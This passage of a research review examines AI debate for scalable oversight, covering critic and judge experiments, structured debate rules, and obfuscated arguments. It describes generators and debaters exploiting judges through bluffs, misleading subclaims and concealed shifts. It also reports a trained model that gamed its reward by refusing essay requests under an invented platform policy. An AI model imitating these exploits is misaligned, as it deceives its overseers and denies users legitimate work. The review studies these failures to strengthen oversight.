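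| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
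| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The answer-only column is the closest match to a fixed reward model. Compared with it, debate still gained 15 to 19 points in the three successful original pairings. On mathematics, debate gained only 5 points for the strongest pairing and nothing for the gpt-oss models, and it lost 5 points for the weakest pairing. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy on mathematics arose because the generator's defence misled the judge, which a developer could avoid by leaving the defence out.

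Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to how well informed the critic was and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two original pairings where debate failed, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16 to 31 per cent with one. Judges in the successful pairings mostly kept checking.

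A judge that writes out its own check may still follow the critic. In the strongest Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop may occur because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but the researchers suspect much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the opinion of a better-informed critic.

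That is a reasonable way to use an honest critic. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented objections. Debate mainly helped the judges reject wrong answers. A commenter on the post objected that this setup is more like an assisted grader than an adversarial debate. The results therefore support giving judges criticism, but they don't establish that it helps to have debaters compete.

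### Frozen critics in training

Kenton and colleagues had less success with untrained critics. In preliminary training runs, debate with a frozen critic did about as well as the generator alone or worse, so they concluded that the critic must train alongside the generator. They describe these runs only briefly, so this finding deserves less weight than their main result. It still seems to conflict with the finding that optimising the critic is unnecessary.

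Differences in optimisation pressure could explain much of the conflict. Best-of-N samples from the same unchanged model on every question, so if one solution in a thousand contains a trick, a draw of 20 includes it only 2 per cent of the time, however highly the judge scores it. Reinforcement learning can keep making the trick more common and carry it from one question to another. An untrained critic may therefore look good enough under best-of-N but fail in a long training run.

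Wu and colleagues saw a frozen critic lose its usefulness in this way in their biography experiment with an outside fact-checker. Late in training, about 81 per cent of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were true, compared with about 60 per cent for the trained critic. Roughly 82 per cent of all the facts in the final biographies from both runs were true, so the frozen critic had become little better than one that picked facts at random.

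The prompts may also matter. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, whereas the critics at Google DeepMind often conceded early in training. A frozen critic that started out similarly would have kept conceding. The number of critiques also differed, and an average over 50 critiques is much less noisy than a single one.

The type of judge explains less than one might expect, given that a judge that answers in one word should gain more from a critique than one that writes a long review. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason at length on LiveCodeBench, only the lone judge's results improved noticeably, and optimising the critic still made little difference. The tasks also differed, though all had objectively checkable answers. Optimisation pressure is the best-supported of these explanations because Wu and colleagues measured its effect directly, though their critic had to convince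 a fact-checker rather than a judge.

### A judge that answers first

If an untrained critic stops being effective, a developer might improve the judge instead. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested several ways to do this after showing how badly an ordinary judge can fail. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school-level mathematics questions and judged its own answers without a reference solution. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. Zhou had the model answer in a short format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of room for convincing mistakes.

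After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three agreed accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65 per cent across three runs.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. It also made a larger Qwen model, which had played no part in training, easier to fool. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhou argues that judges who look at the same answer all respond to how plausible it seems, so training for plausibility can fool them all at once.

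The successful remedy was to "de-anchor" the judge, that is, to stop the proposed answer from influencing the judge's own solution. When simply asked to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2 per cent, even though the proposed answer remained visible.

A stricter version hides the proposed answer until the judge has solved the problem, then accepts it only if the two match. A wrong answer can pass this test only if the judge makes exactly the same mistake. If the judge works independently of the answer, its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions:

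P(accept | answer wrong) ≤ 1 − P(judge solves the question | answer wrong)

When Zhou used this judge for training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This shows that a fixed judge can resist exploitation, but not that it can improve a model much, because the model's accuracy barely changed. Even training on the true answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points in this setup, probably because the answer format left little room for reasoning.

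The remedy also depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou's judge could reason at length and solved 93 per cent of the questions, while the model in training answered only 20 per cent correctly. Debate is meant for cases where the judge is weaker than the model it judges. The Google DeepMind judge solved about two thirds of its problems, so if it had checked answers against a single attempt of its own, it would have rejected roughly a third of the correct ones. It would also have rewarded a generator for copying any mistake the judge made consistently.

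Zhou found this limit in a programming experiment that used the judge's verdicts to select the best of 16 solutions. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the share of selected programs the judge accepted and the share that worked differed by 38 percentage points, and by 23 points when the judge had to write its own solution first. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, writing a solution first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points. The exact-match version also needs a final answer to compare, which a research plan or long summary lacks.

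Zhou did not test debate and describes it as a separate, complementary mechanism. To combine the two, a judge could record its own answer before reading the critic's objection. This might make a bluff less persuasive while still letting the critic point out an error the judge had missed.

### Longer reasoning and better instructions

On open-ended tasks, a judge often has no answer to commit to, but it can reason for longer before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which they used as the standard of quality. Some judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train several small language models.

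Judges that scored without reasoning first failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, exploitation came later and the large model's scores peaked higher, but those scores always fell eventually. Question-specific criteria written by the large model did not prevent the decline. With reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

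The outputs showed that the apparent success was a more general exploit. When asked for an essay about good habits, a small Llama model refused, invented a platform policy against writing essays, marked the response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The large model kept rewarding this strategy even after they rewrote the large model's instructions to warn against it.

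The exploit also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' responses, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. A developer who tracked only the large model's scores or the benchmark would have concluded that the reasoning judge had solved the problem. Tests of debate on open-ended tasks could mislead in the same way, because a stronger judge may have to replace the answer key.

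The reasoning judges succeeded by this measure only if they had learned from the large model's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the judges had learned from scores alone, the trained models fooled them but not the large model. Judges that learned from the reasoning may have copied the large model's weaknesses along with its standards, which would explain why outputs that fooled them also fooled the large model.

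As in the experiments of Lyu, Zhao and Qin, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did little to predict how well it would work in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first agreed slightly more closely with the large model than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but it led to much lower scores in training. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes from similar findings that developers must test a reward on the outputs that training produces.

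Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to help a lone judge. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it judged better, in the hope that a correct solution would expose the errors in a wrong one. The generator exploited this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In the second, the generator had to write short, numbered steps for the judge to check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the generator's reasoning.

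These failures show that making a judge's task look easier doesn't always make the judge harder to exploit. They don't rule out better versions of either method, because the pairwise test was a preliminary run without separate validation problems, and the step-by-step test made checking easier but also handicapped the generator.

### Retraining the judge

A developer can also retrain the reward model as the language model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the usual training cycle four times. In each round, they used a large reward model in place of people to label new outputs from the latest language model, then trained a new, smaller reward model and optimised against it.

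Overoptimization shrank with each round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero at high KL divergence, while in later rounds it stayed positive. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping all the earlier preference data worked best. Combining reward models from different rounds helped little with small models but more with larger ones.

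Restarting from the original language model in each round was the safest choice. Models that had already learned to exploit a reward model were hard to repair, even with a better reward model. This is a reason to prevent exploits early, by debate or any other method, instead of waiting for the next round of retraining.

Newer methods update the reward model while the language model is still learning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had come to give apologies high scores, so the language model produced them until training collapsed. The proposed remedy gives the reward model the language model's internal activations, which change as it learns, so that a fixed pattern should not keep getting high scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) instead updates the reward model on groups of fresh outputs at every training step.

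The difficulty is getting new information about which outputs are good. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward signals that a model generates entirely by itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, so human preferences are still needed.

Developers can also train a reward model on attacks before using it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained with such reward models drifted less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their outputs. These results are encouraging, but the study by Liu and colleagues shows how misleading an AI judge's preference can be.

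Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than repeated updating to keep working as models improve, but they did not compare the two methods experimentally.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained the same generator with a trained critic, a frozen critic and an improved judge using equal computing power. A convincing test would start from the same judge in every run and include an answer key that the training never uses. The frozen critic should write several critiques per answer, using the computing power saved by not training it. One run should have the judge commit to its own answer first, and another should retrain the judge on a fixed number of new labels.

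The runs would have to continue well past the point where the judge fails on its own. If accuracy then fell with the panel of frozen critics but held steady with the trained critic, that would justify the extra resources debate requires. If the judge that commits to an answer first did as well as debate, the test would need problems too hard for the judge to solve.

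## What questions about subclaims and cross-examination add

In the 2026 training runs, the judge weighed a complete solution against an objection to it. In fuller versions of debate, the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge has only one small point to decide. A fixed reward model lacks this protection because it scores the whole answer at once and nobody can direct it to the step that matters.

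In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe rules they developed for such debates at OpenAI in 2019. People served as both debaters and judges, and the debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most 10 minutes. Free-form debates were not reliable enough, even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one and could question the debaters.

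### From a claim to a single invoice

Under the 2019 rules, each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and then objects to the other's claims. The other debater can either concede an objection, which then becomes part of its argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate stops at a set depth or when no challenged objections remain. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

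In an invented example, a council asks whether repairs to its town hall stayed within a budget of £1 million. The players have read the several hundred invoices, but the judge does not have time to read them. To keep the example short, only the generator makes claims.

1. The generator says the repairs cost £940,000: £410,000 for labour, £330,000 for materials and £200,000 for everything else.
2. The critic objects that materials cost £430,000. Conceding this would bring the total to £1,040,000, so the generator challenges the objection.
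3. The generator divides the materials into £180,000 for steel, £90,000 for concrete and £60,000 for other materials. The critic objects that steel cost £280,000, and the generator challenges again.
4. The generator lists two steel invoices, for £100,000 and £80,000, and says there were no others. The critic produces a third, for £100,000.
5. The judge reads the third invoice, sees that it is for steel used in the town hall, and rules for the critic.

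The judge reaches the right verdict after reading one invoice. If the total is false, at least one of its parts is false or the parts don't add up to it, so a critic that knows where the error lies can trace it to something the judge can check. Barnes described a similar process on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which one debater has a tree of arguments in mind and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent has searched the tree and the leaf it chose is sound, the judge has reason to trust the rest.

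### The exploits behind the rules

In *Debate update*, published later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano explain which exploit each rule was meant to stop. In free-form debates, liars often evaded questions. For example, when an honest debater asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied, the liar asked what that meant and changed the subject with a new question. Structured rounds make this harder, because the claims are on record and the next round deals with only one of them.

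A liar can also mislead with true claims. Suppose labour, materials and equipment did cost £940,000, but the architect charged another £100,000. The critic then has no false figure to attack. Each round therefore includes an extra question about which answer the claims support, and the critic can continue the debate on that question.

Cross-examination stops a dishonest debater from changing what its words mean. Suppose the third invoice was for reinforcing bars. If the critic disputes the steel figure, the generator can say that it counted the bars under other materials. If the critic disputes the figure for other materials, the generator can say that it counted the bars as steel. To prevent this, a copy of each debater is saved whenever it makes a statement. The critic asks the generator's copy whether "steel" includes reinforcing bars. The copy doesn't know which figure the critic will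 dispute, so it can't choose its answer to protect that figure. The critic can then dispute whichever figure the answer makes false, and can quote the copy if the generator later contradicts it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and making it commit to whether a statement is true. This is easy with a language model because, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out, a developer can run the same model without the earlier messages.

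In another exploit, a dishonest debater returns to the same question whenever it gets to choose the next topic, so the debate never reaches a claim the judge understands. Under the later rules, a debater has to give up a little of its score to choose the next topic, and the debate ends if neither side is willing to.

Scoring rules can discourage debaters from overstating their certainty. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. An honest debater says 98 per cent and a liar says 99.99 per cent. If the debater whose estimate proves closer wins, the liar wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets its best average score by stating its real belief. With a logarithmic score, the liar does about 0.02 better than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 worse when it is false. Over 100 such claims,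 the liar on average gains about 2 points on the true ones and loses about 10.6 on the false ones, relative to the honest debater.

Another rule covers claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that at least one of two claims is false but not know which. Giving each a 50 per cent chance would hide this, so the debater states the chance that the second claim is true if the first is, which here is zero.

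These rules came from debates between people and may not work as well in training. Under cross-examination, a dishonest debater does best when its answers are unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with those of its own copies. The OpenAI team suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

### Less room for persuasion, more places to go wrong

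A critic that claims there is a catastrophic flaw can sway a judge reading a long solution, because the judge can't check every step and has to decide how seriously to take the warning. The same language has little effect when the judge only has to decide whether an invoice is for steel. Narrowing the question should also work against dishonest critics. A critic that attacks a correct total has to specify which part is wrong, and then which part of that part, until it is disputing an invoice that the judge can read. The critics that won by bluffing in the 2026 training runs never had to narrow their claims in this way.

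However, the verdict then depends entirely on the judge's answer to one small question, and an opponent may be able to choose which one. Suppose each claim splits into three and the debate lasts three rounds, so that it can end on any of 27 small questions. If the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of such questions, independently, there is a 24 per cent chance that it is wrong about at least one. With a fourth round there are 81 possible questions, and the chance rises to 56 per cent. A dishonest debater that knows where the judge's error lies can try to steer the debate there. A judge's average accuracy on small questions can therefore make it look much safer than it is. Because of this risk, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose the branch in their tests.

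Splitting an argument into subclaims also requires the judge to notice very small differences. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest physics arguments as trees, and less than half of each tree contained about 30 claims. Judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps all being true, it has a 74 per cent chance of being true when each step has a 99 per cent chance, and a 97 per cent chance when each step has a 99.9 per cent chance. The judge therefore has to distinguish 99 from 99.9 per cent on each step to know how strong the whole argument is.

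Other errors come from how a player divides the problem. In the human debates, the dishonest side often broke the question down misleadingly and then made true claims within that breakdown. The extra question about what the claims support lets the critic object, but deciding whether a breakdown is fair may be almost as hard as answering the original question. A small claim also loses the context that made its meaning clear, which gives a liar more ambiguity to exploit. And the critic can follow a flaw down the tree of claims only if it knows roughly where the flaw is.

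Irving and colleagues raised another concern about human judges. One false supporting claim is enough to lose a debate, even if the debater's other points are good. But a judge who was moved by one of those points may not want to rule against the debater over a minor error elsewhere.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Perfect debaters can establish the answer to any problem in PSPACE before a judge that is only a polynomial-time algorithm, which shows how much narrowing could achieve. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

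Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation far too long for the judge to run. As in the debate about counting primes, each round halves the disputed stretch until the players disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A simulation of a trillion steps needs about 40 rounds. The method works only if the simulation involves no chance.

The judge must also be able to read a description of the simulation at each stage. Cross-examination removes this requirement, because a player can ask a copy of its opponent about a single entry in a record that is too long to write out. The copy doesn't know why the player is asking, so it has to answer as if the whole record were already fixed. This extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Both results assume debaters with unlimited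 computing power.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. One player writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge needs about 30 bits to read the gate's position and three more to read its output and two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would be this efficient. Reading so little saves the judge time but does not make the judge harder to fool, and a mistake about one of those bits can reverse the verdict.

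Manipulation can occur even when the judge's verdict is correct, and measuring the judge's accuracy would not detect it. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a debate in which one player reports a probability for each step of a computation and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. They prove that the first player can shift every report slightly, with almost no effect on its chance of winning, and use the shifts to convey information unrelated to the verdict. In their example, a debater truthfully arguing that a bridge is unsafe picks evidence that also suggests poor maintenance.

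Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average shift over several rounds. Averaging partly cancels random errors but not a steady shift, so a check over 100 rounds can detect a shift a tenth as large as a one-round check can. However, the judge has more to verify.

### Judges who ask questions

Early experiments with human and AI debaters mostly used reading comprehension tasks in which the debaters could see a story that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debates between people helped the judge. It recommended letting judges ask for clarification and require a debater to support a point. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

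*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) included an interactive format that let the judge pick out a subproblem and question either debater. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the verdicts further. But a debater who can read a story hidden from the judge can win by quoting it, which is easier than explaining a difficult argument to a judge who knows less. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to other tasks. On those without hidden information, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

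A newer experiment suggests that a judge's questions are a poor substitute for an opposing debater. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, where the judge's role is to ask a single expert probing questions, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate group started lower, which gave it more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

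### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) adds layers of review instead of breaking an answer into parts. A critic compares two answers and gives its own answer. At the next level, another critic compares two critiques, and so on. Nobody earns a reward for winning, and a critic can reject everything it reads.

The researchers first tested multi-level critique with 32 university graduates. Because each extra level takes more work, they also compared a third-level critique with a majority vote among enough lower-level judgements to take about the same effort.

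| Level | Maths, one person | Maths, vote | English, one person | English, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Critique of a critique | 90.6% | 91.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 93.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

On maths, the last level improves on one person at the first level by 27 points, but on a vote of equal effort by only 8. On English, the improvement falls from 18 points to 10. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using more people's work, but not all of it.

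The results were less consistent when people reviewed answers and critiques by AI models on harder questions. On maths, people scored 43.8 per cent alone, 68.8 per cent when they critiqued answers from Qwen2.5-72B, 70.3 per cent at the second level, and 65.6 per cent at the third. People scored lower at the third level than at the second in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

AI critics mostly failed to improve on the original answers. Qwen2.5-14B got the question right 55.5 per cent of the time when it compared a right answer with a wrong one, but only 1.1 per cent of the time when both answers were wrong. Extra layers of critics are of little use if every critic accepts the mistake. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not eliminate reward hacking, and they did not train any model against it.

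### A fixed judge under a determined search

Most of these experiments measured a judge's accuracy once, without training any player to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing resistance to optimisation by adding rebuttals to their training runs. The rebuttals slowed the decline of a weakened judge, but neither player could question the other or move the debate to a subclaim.

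In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested a fixed judge against heavily optimised play on a much simpler task. They trained a small neural network as the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six bright pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to mislead the judge. A search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels, trying 10,000 continuations before each move.

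The honest player won 74.4 per cent of the time when the liar could win by getting the judge to name any wrong digit. When the liar had to commit to a particular false digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time, even though Irving and colleagues counted the liar as the winner if any of the nine false digits worked. With four pixels, commitment raised the honest player's win rate from 59.7 to 85.2 per cent. Cross-examination is meant to have the same effect because it also stops a liar from changing its story during the debate.

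This is direct evidence that commitment can make a fixed judge harder to exploit, but only in a game where the evidence can't be false. The experiment also used only one strength of search, so it can't show how quickly the judge's accuracy would fall under more optimisation. Most of the lies that still worked involved a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark gap where one of its strokes should be, but the rules did not allow it.

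## Flaws that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate

Narrowing a dispute works only if the critic can identify which branch contains the flaw. In the town hall example, the critic had read the invoices. Suppose instead that it has seen the accounts of thousands of similar repairs and is sure that £940,000 is too low, but can't tell which of the several hundred entries is wrong. It has to pick an entry more or less at random, and the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

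Cases like this are the best reason to think debate shifts exploitation to different errors instead of reducing it. A critic can stop careless errors and bluffs from being rewarded, but the generator can still gain by giving false answers whose errors the critic can't point to. Buhl and colleagues name such arguments as the main way a trained debate could fail to match the full procedure in their safety case.

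### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano described the problem after the human debates at OpenAI. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and:

- a small number of false steps is enough to make the argument invalid
- the argument is so long that a simple search is unlikely to find one of them
- neither debater knows where they are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

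They also describe how to build one. The debater starts with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true, and looks for a related subclaim. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It must also be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those two claims in the same way.

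A version in formal logic shows how this hides the error. Let F be the false conclusion and A any statement with an even chance of being true. The debater claims A, and also claims "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first is false. Splitting both claims in a similar way gives four, each equally likely to be the only false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one error, and the debater never needs to know where it is.

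### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number has factors without finding them. It then offers a two-part proof that the test is reliable: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies the test's reliability.

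The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims separately that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it could always tell which side of X the smaller factor was on, it could find that factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but nobody is known to have factored RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the honest proof's two parts is wrong but that it can't tell which.

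*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) extends the example by dividing the range into many intervals and having the liar claim, for each one, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. The liar can make them with almost no effort, but the opponent would have to search every interval to be sure of finding a false one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be a problem for debate in practice. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof about the primality test is much easier than factoring. The judge could then treat the failure to find an error as evidence for the proof, but not for the claims about factors. They expect practical cases to be harder to tell apart, and note that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

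### What the physics debates showed

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied, including the iceberg puzzle and the questions about a circular train track and a ball on a string. Nothing in the early branches showed which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than going through every claim. Dishonest debaters could also use this tactic in free-form debates, but there they already had other ways to win, such as evading questions.

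This evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. They had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed" them, and concluded that someone could become good at it with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes also thought the subject mattered. She might notice that an argument in mechanics took a strangely complicated route, but she would have no idea which routes were normal in quantum physics, and the judge of a debate is usually in that position.

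*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem when people debated questions about stories. That setting is easier because an opponent can often refute a false claim about a story by quoting a passage, which isn't possible with a long chain of reasoning. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that these arguments may often be hard to build. A dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many claims. This is easy with prime factors, but in other problems the claims might soon contradict each other.

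### How many steps the critic would have to check

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the critic has no idea which. A debate that follows one branch to its end checks one step, so the critic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. The critic would have to check 900 steps for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If 200 steps were false, 11 checks would be enough, because the chance of missing all the false steps would be about 0.8¹¹, or less than 9 per cent.

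In the earlier example, the exploit fooled a lone judge 95 per cent of the time and honest attempts won 75 per cent of the time. Even a critic that never discredited honest work had to expose the exploit at least 21 per cent of the time to deter it. A single check exposes this false argument only 0.1 per cent of the time, so the argument wins 94.9 per cent of the time and training favours it over honest attempts.

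| False steps in 1,000 | Chance that one check finds one | Checks needed to deter the exploit | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 211 | 900 |
| 10 | 1% | 24 | 205 |
| 50 | 5% | 5 | 44 |
| 200 | 20% | 2 | 11 |

Deterring a flawed argument takes fewer checks than reliably detecting its flaws, but still far more than one if the argument contains only a few errors. Harder questions require more checks because honest attempts win less often. If they win only 40 per cent of the time, the critic has to check 579 steps to deter an argument with a single error.

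A capable critic could read 1,000 short steps. A flaw becomes hard to locate when there are far too many steps to read, or when checking one step takes a long calculation, such as working out whether a number has a prime factor in a given interval. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the more practical example of computer code that fails in a way neither player can readily identify.

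The table also shows that even a very long argument can be easy to check if it stays valid despite a few errors, because a liar would need many false steps to reach a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano therefore suggest that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough or robust enough for a random search to find a flaw.

### Why a judge cannot distrust every long argument

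A judge could protect itself by rejecting any long argument that depends on every step being right, but it would then also reject many true answers. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest counterpart to the obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but a few errors would ruin the argument, and it is too long to search for them. The dishonest debater claims that there is an error somewhere. In both cases, the judge hears one debater say the argument is probably sound and the other say it probably isn't, and neither can prove their claim.

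Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps a judge decide whether the whole argument is sound. Suppose the judge thinks that a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be flawless or to contain one false step. If it checks 100 random steps and finds them all sound, its confidence that the argument is flawless should rise only to 53 per cent. If it checks 900 and finds them all sound, its confidence should rise to 91 per cent.

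The honest debater could get around this by convincing the judge that its opponent would have found an error if there were one. But the honest debater may not know whether that is true, or may know it only through experience it can't explain. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested a further debate about whether the argument looked suspicious. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion may rest on a feel for which approaches to a physics problem get messy. A dishonest argument can still succeed if an expert finds it odd but can't explain why to the judge.

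Much of what a trained model knows may be hard to defend for the same reason. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To justify the rule step by step, the model could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and challenge its opponent to dispute either figure. But neither debater would remember the data well enough to know which figure to dispute.

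Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to win by correctly arguing that a question is too hard to settle, but warned that debate is useless if this is the best argument on every question. A judge that rejected all long arguments during training would make the exploit less successful, but would also reject honest attempts at questions that need them. The generator would learn to prefer answers with short defences, whether or not they were true. A judge that expressed doubt about long arguments would do less harm than one that rejected them outright. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* argues that debate should still be useful for oversight if judges can avoid being confidently wrong, even when they can't verify every answer.

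The limit on searching also reduces what debate can achieve in theory. The results for PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, Barnes and Christiano write, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). In this class, a prover supplies a single proof of polynomial length, and a checker verifies it in polynomial time, using random choices and accepting a small chance of error. MA is therefore roughly NP with a randomised checker. A single model could establish conclusions in NP without an opponent, so the theoretical advantage of adding one largely disappears.

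If the debaters can write out and check a whole argument, the opponent can still save the judge a great deal of work by showing it just the faulty step. Debate might then verify arguments too long for a person to read, but not ones too long for the models to write out.

### Other reasons a flaw can survive

A critic can also fail to challenge a wrong answer because it judges the answer correct, as it often will when both players share the same weights. More time to search would help a critic that detects a flaw it can't locate, as in an obfuscated argument, but a critic with a shared blind spot has no reason to search. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* raised a similar concern about critics and judges from the same model family, and suggested trying critics from a different family.

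When the critic and the judge share a blind spot, the critic loses its advantage over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate did not help without this advantage. An obfuscated argument makes the advantage hard to use, because the critic can say that the answer is wrong but can't show why. The critic's claim alone is weak evidence when training has rewarded it for attacking every answer.

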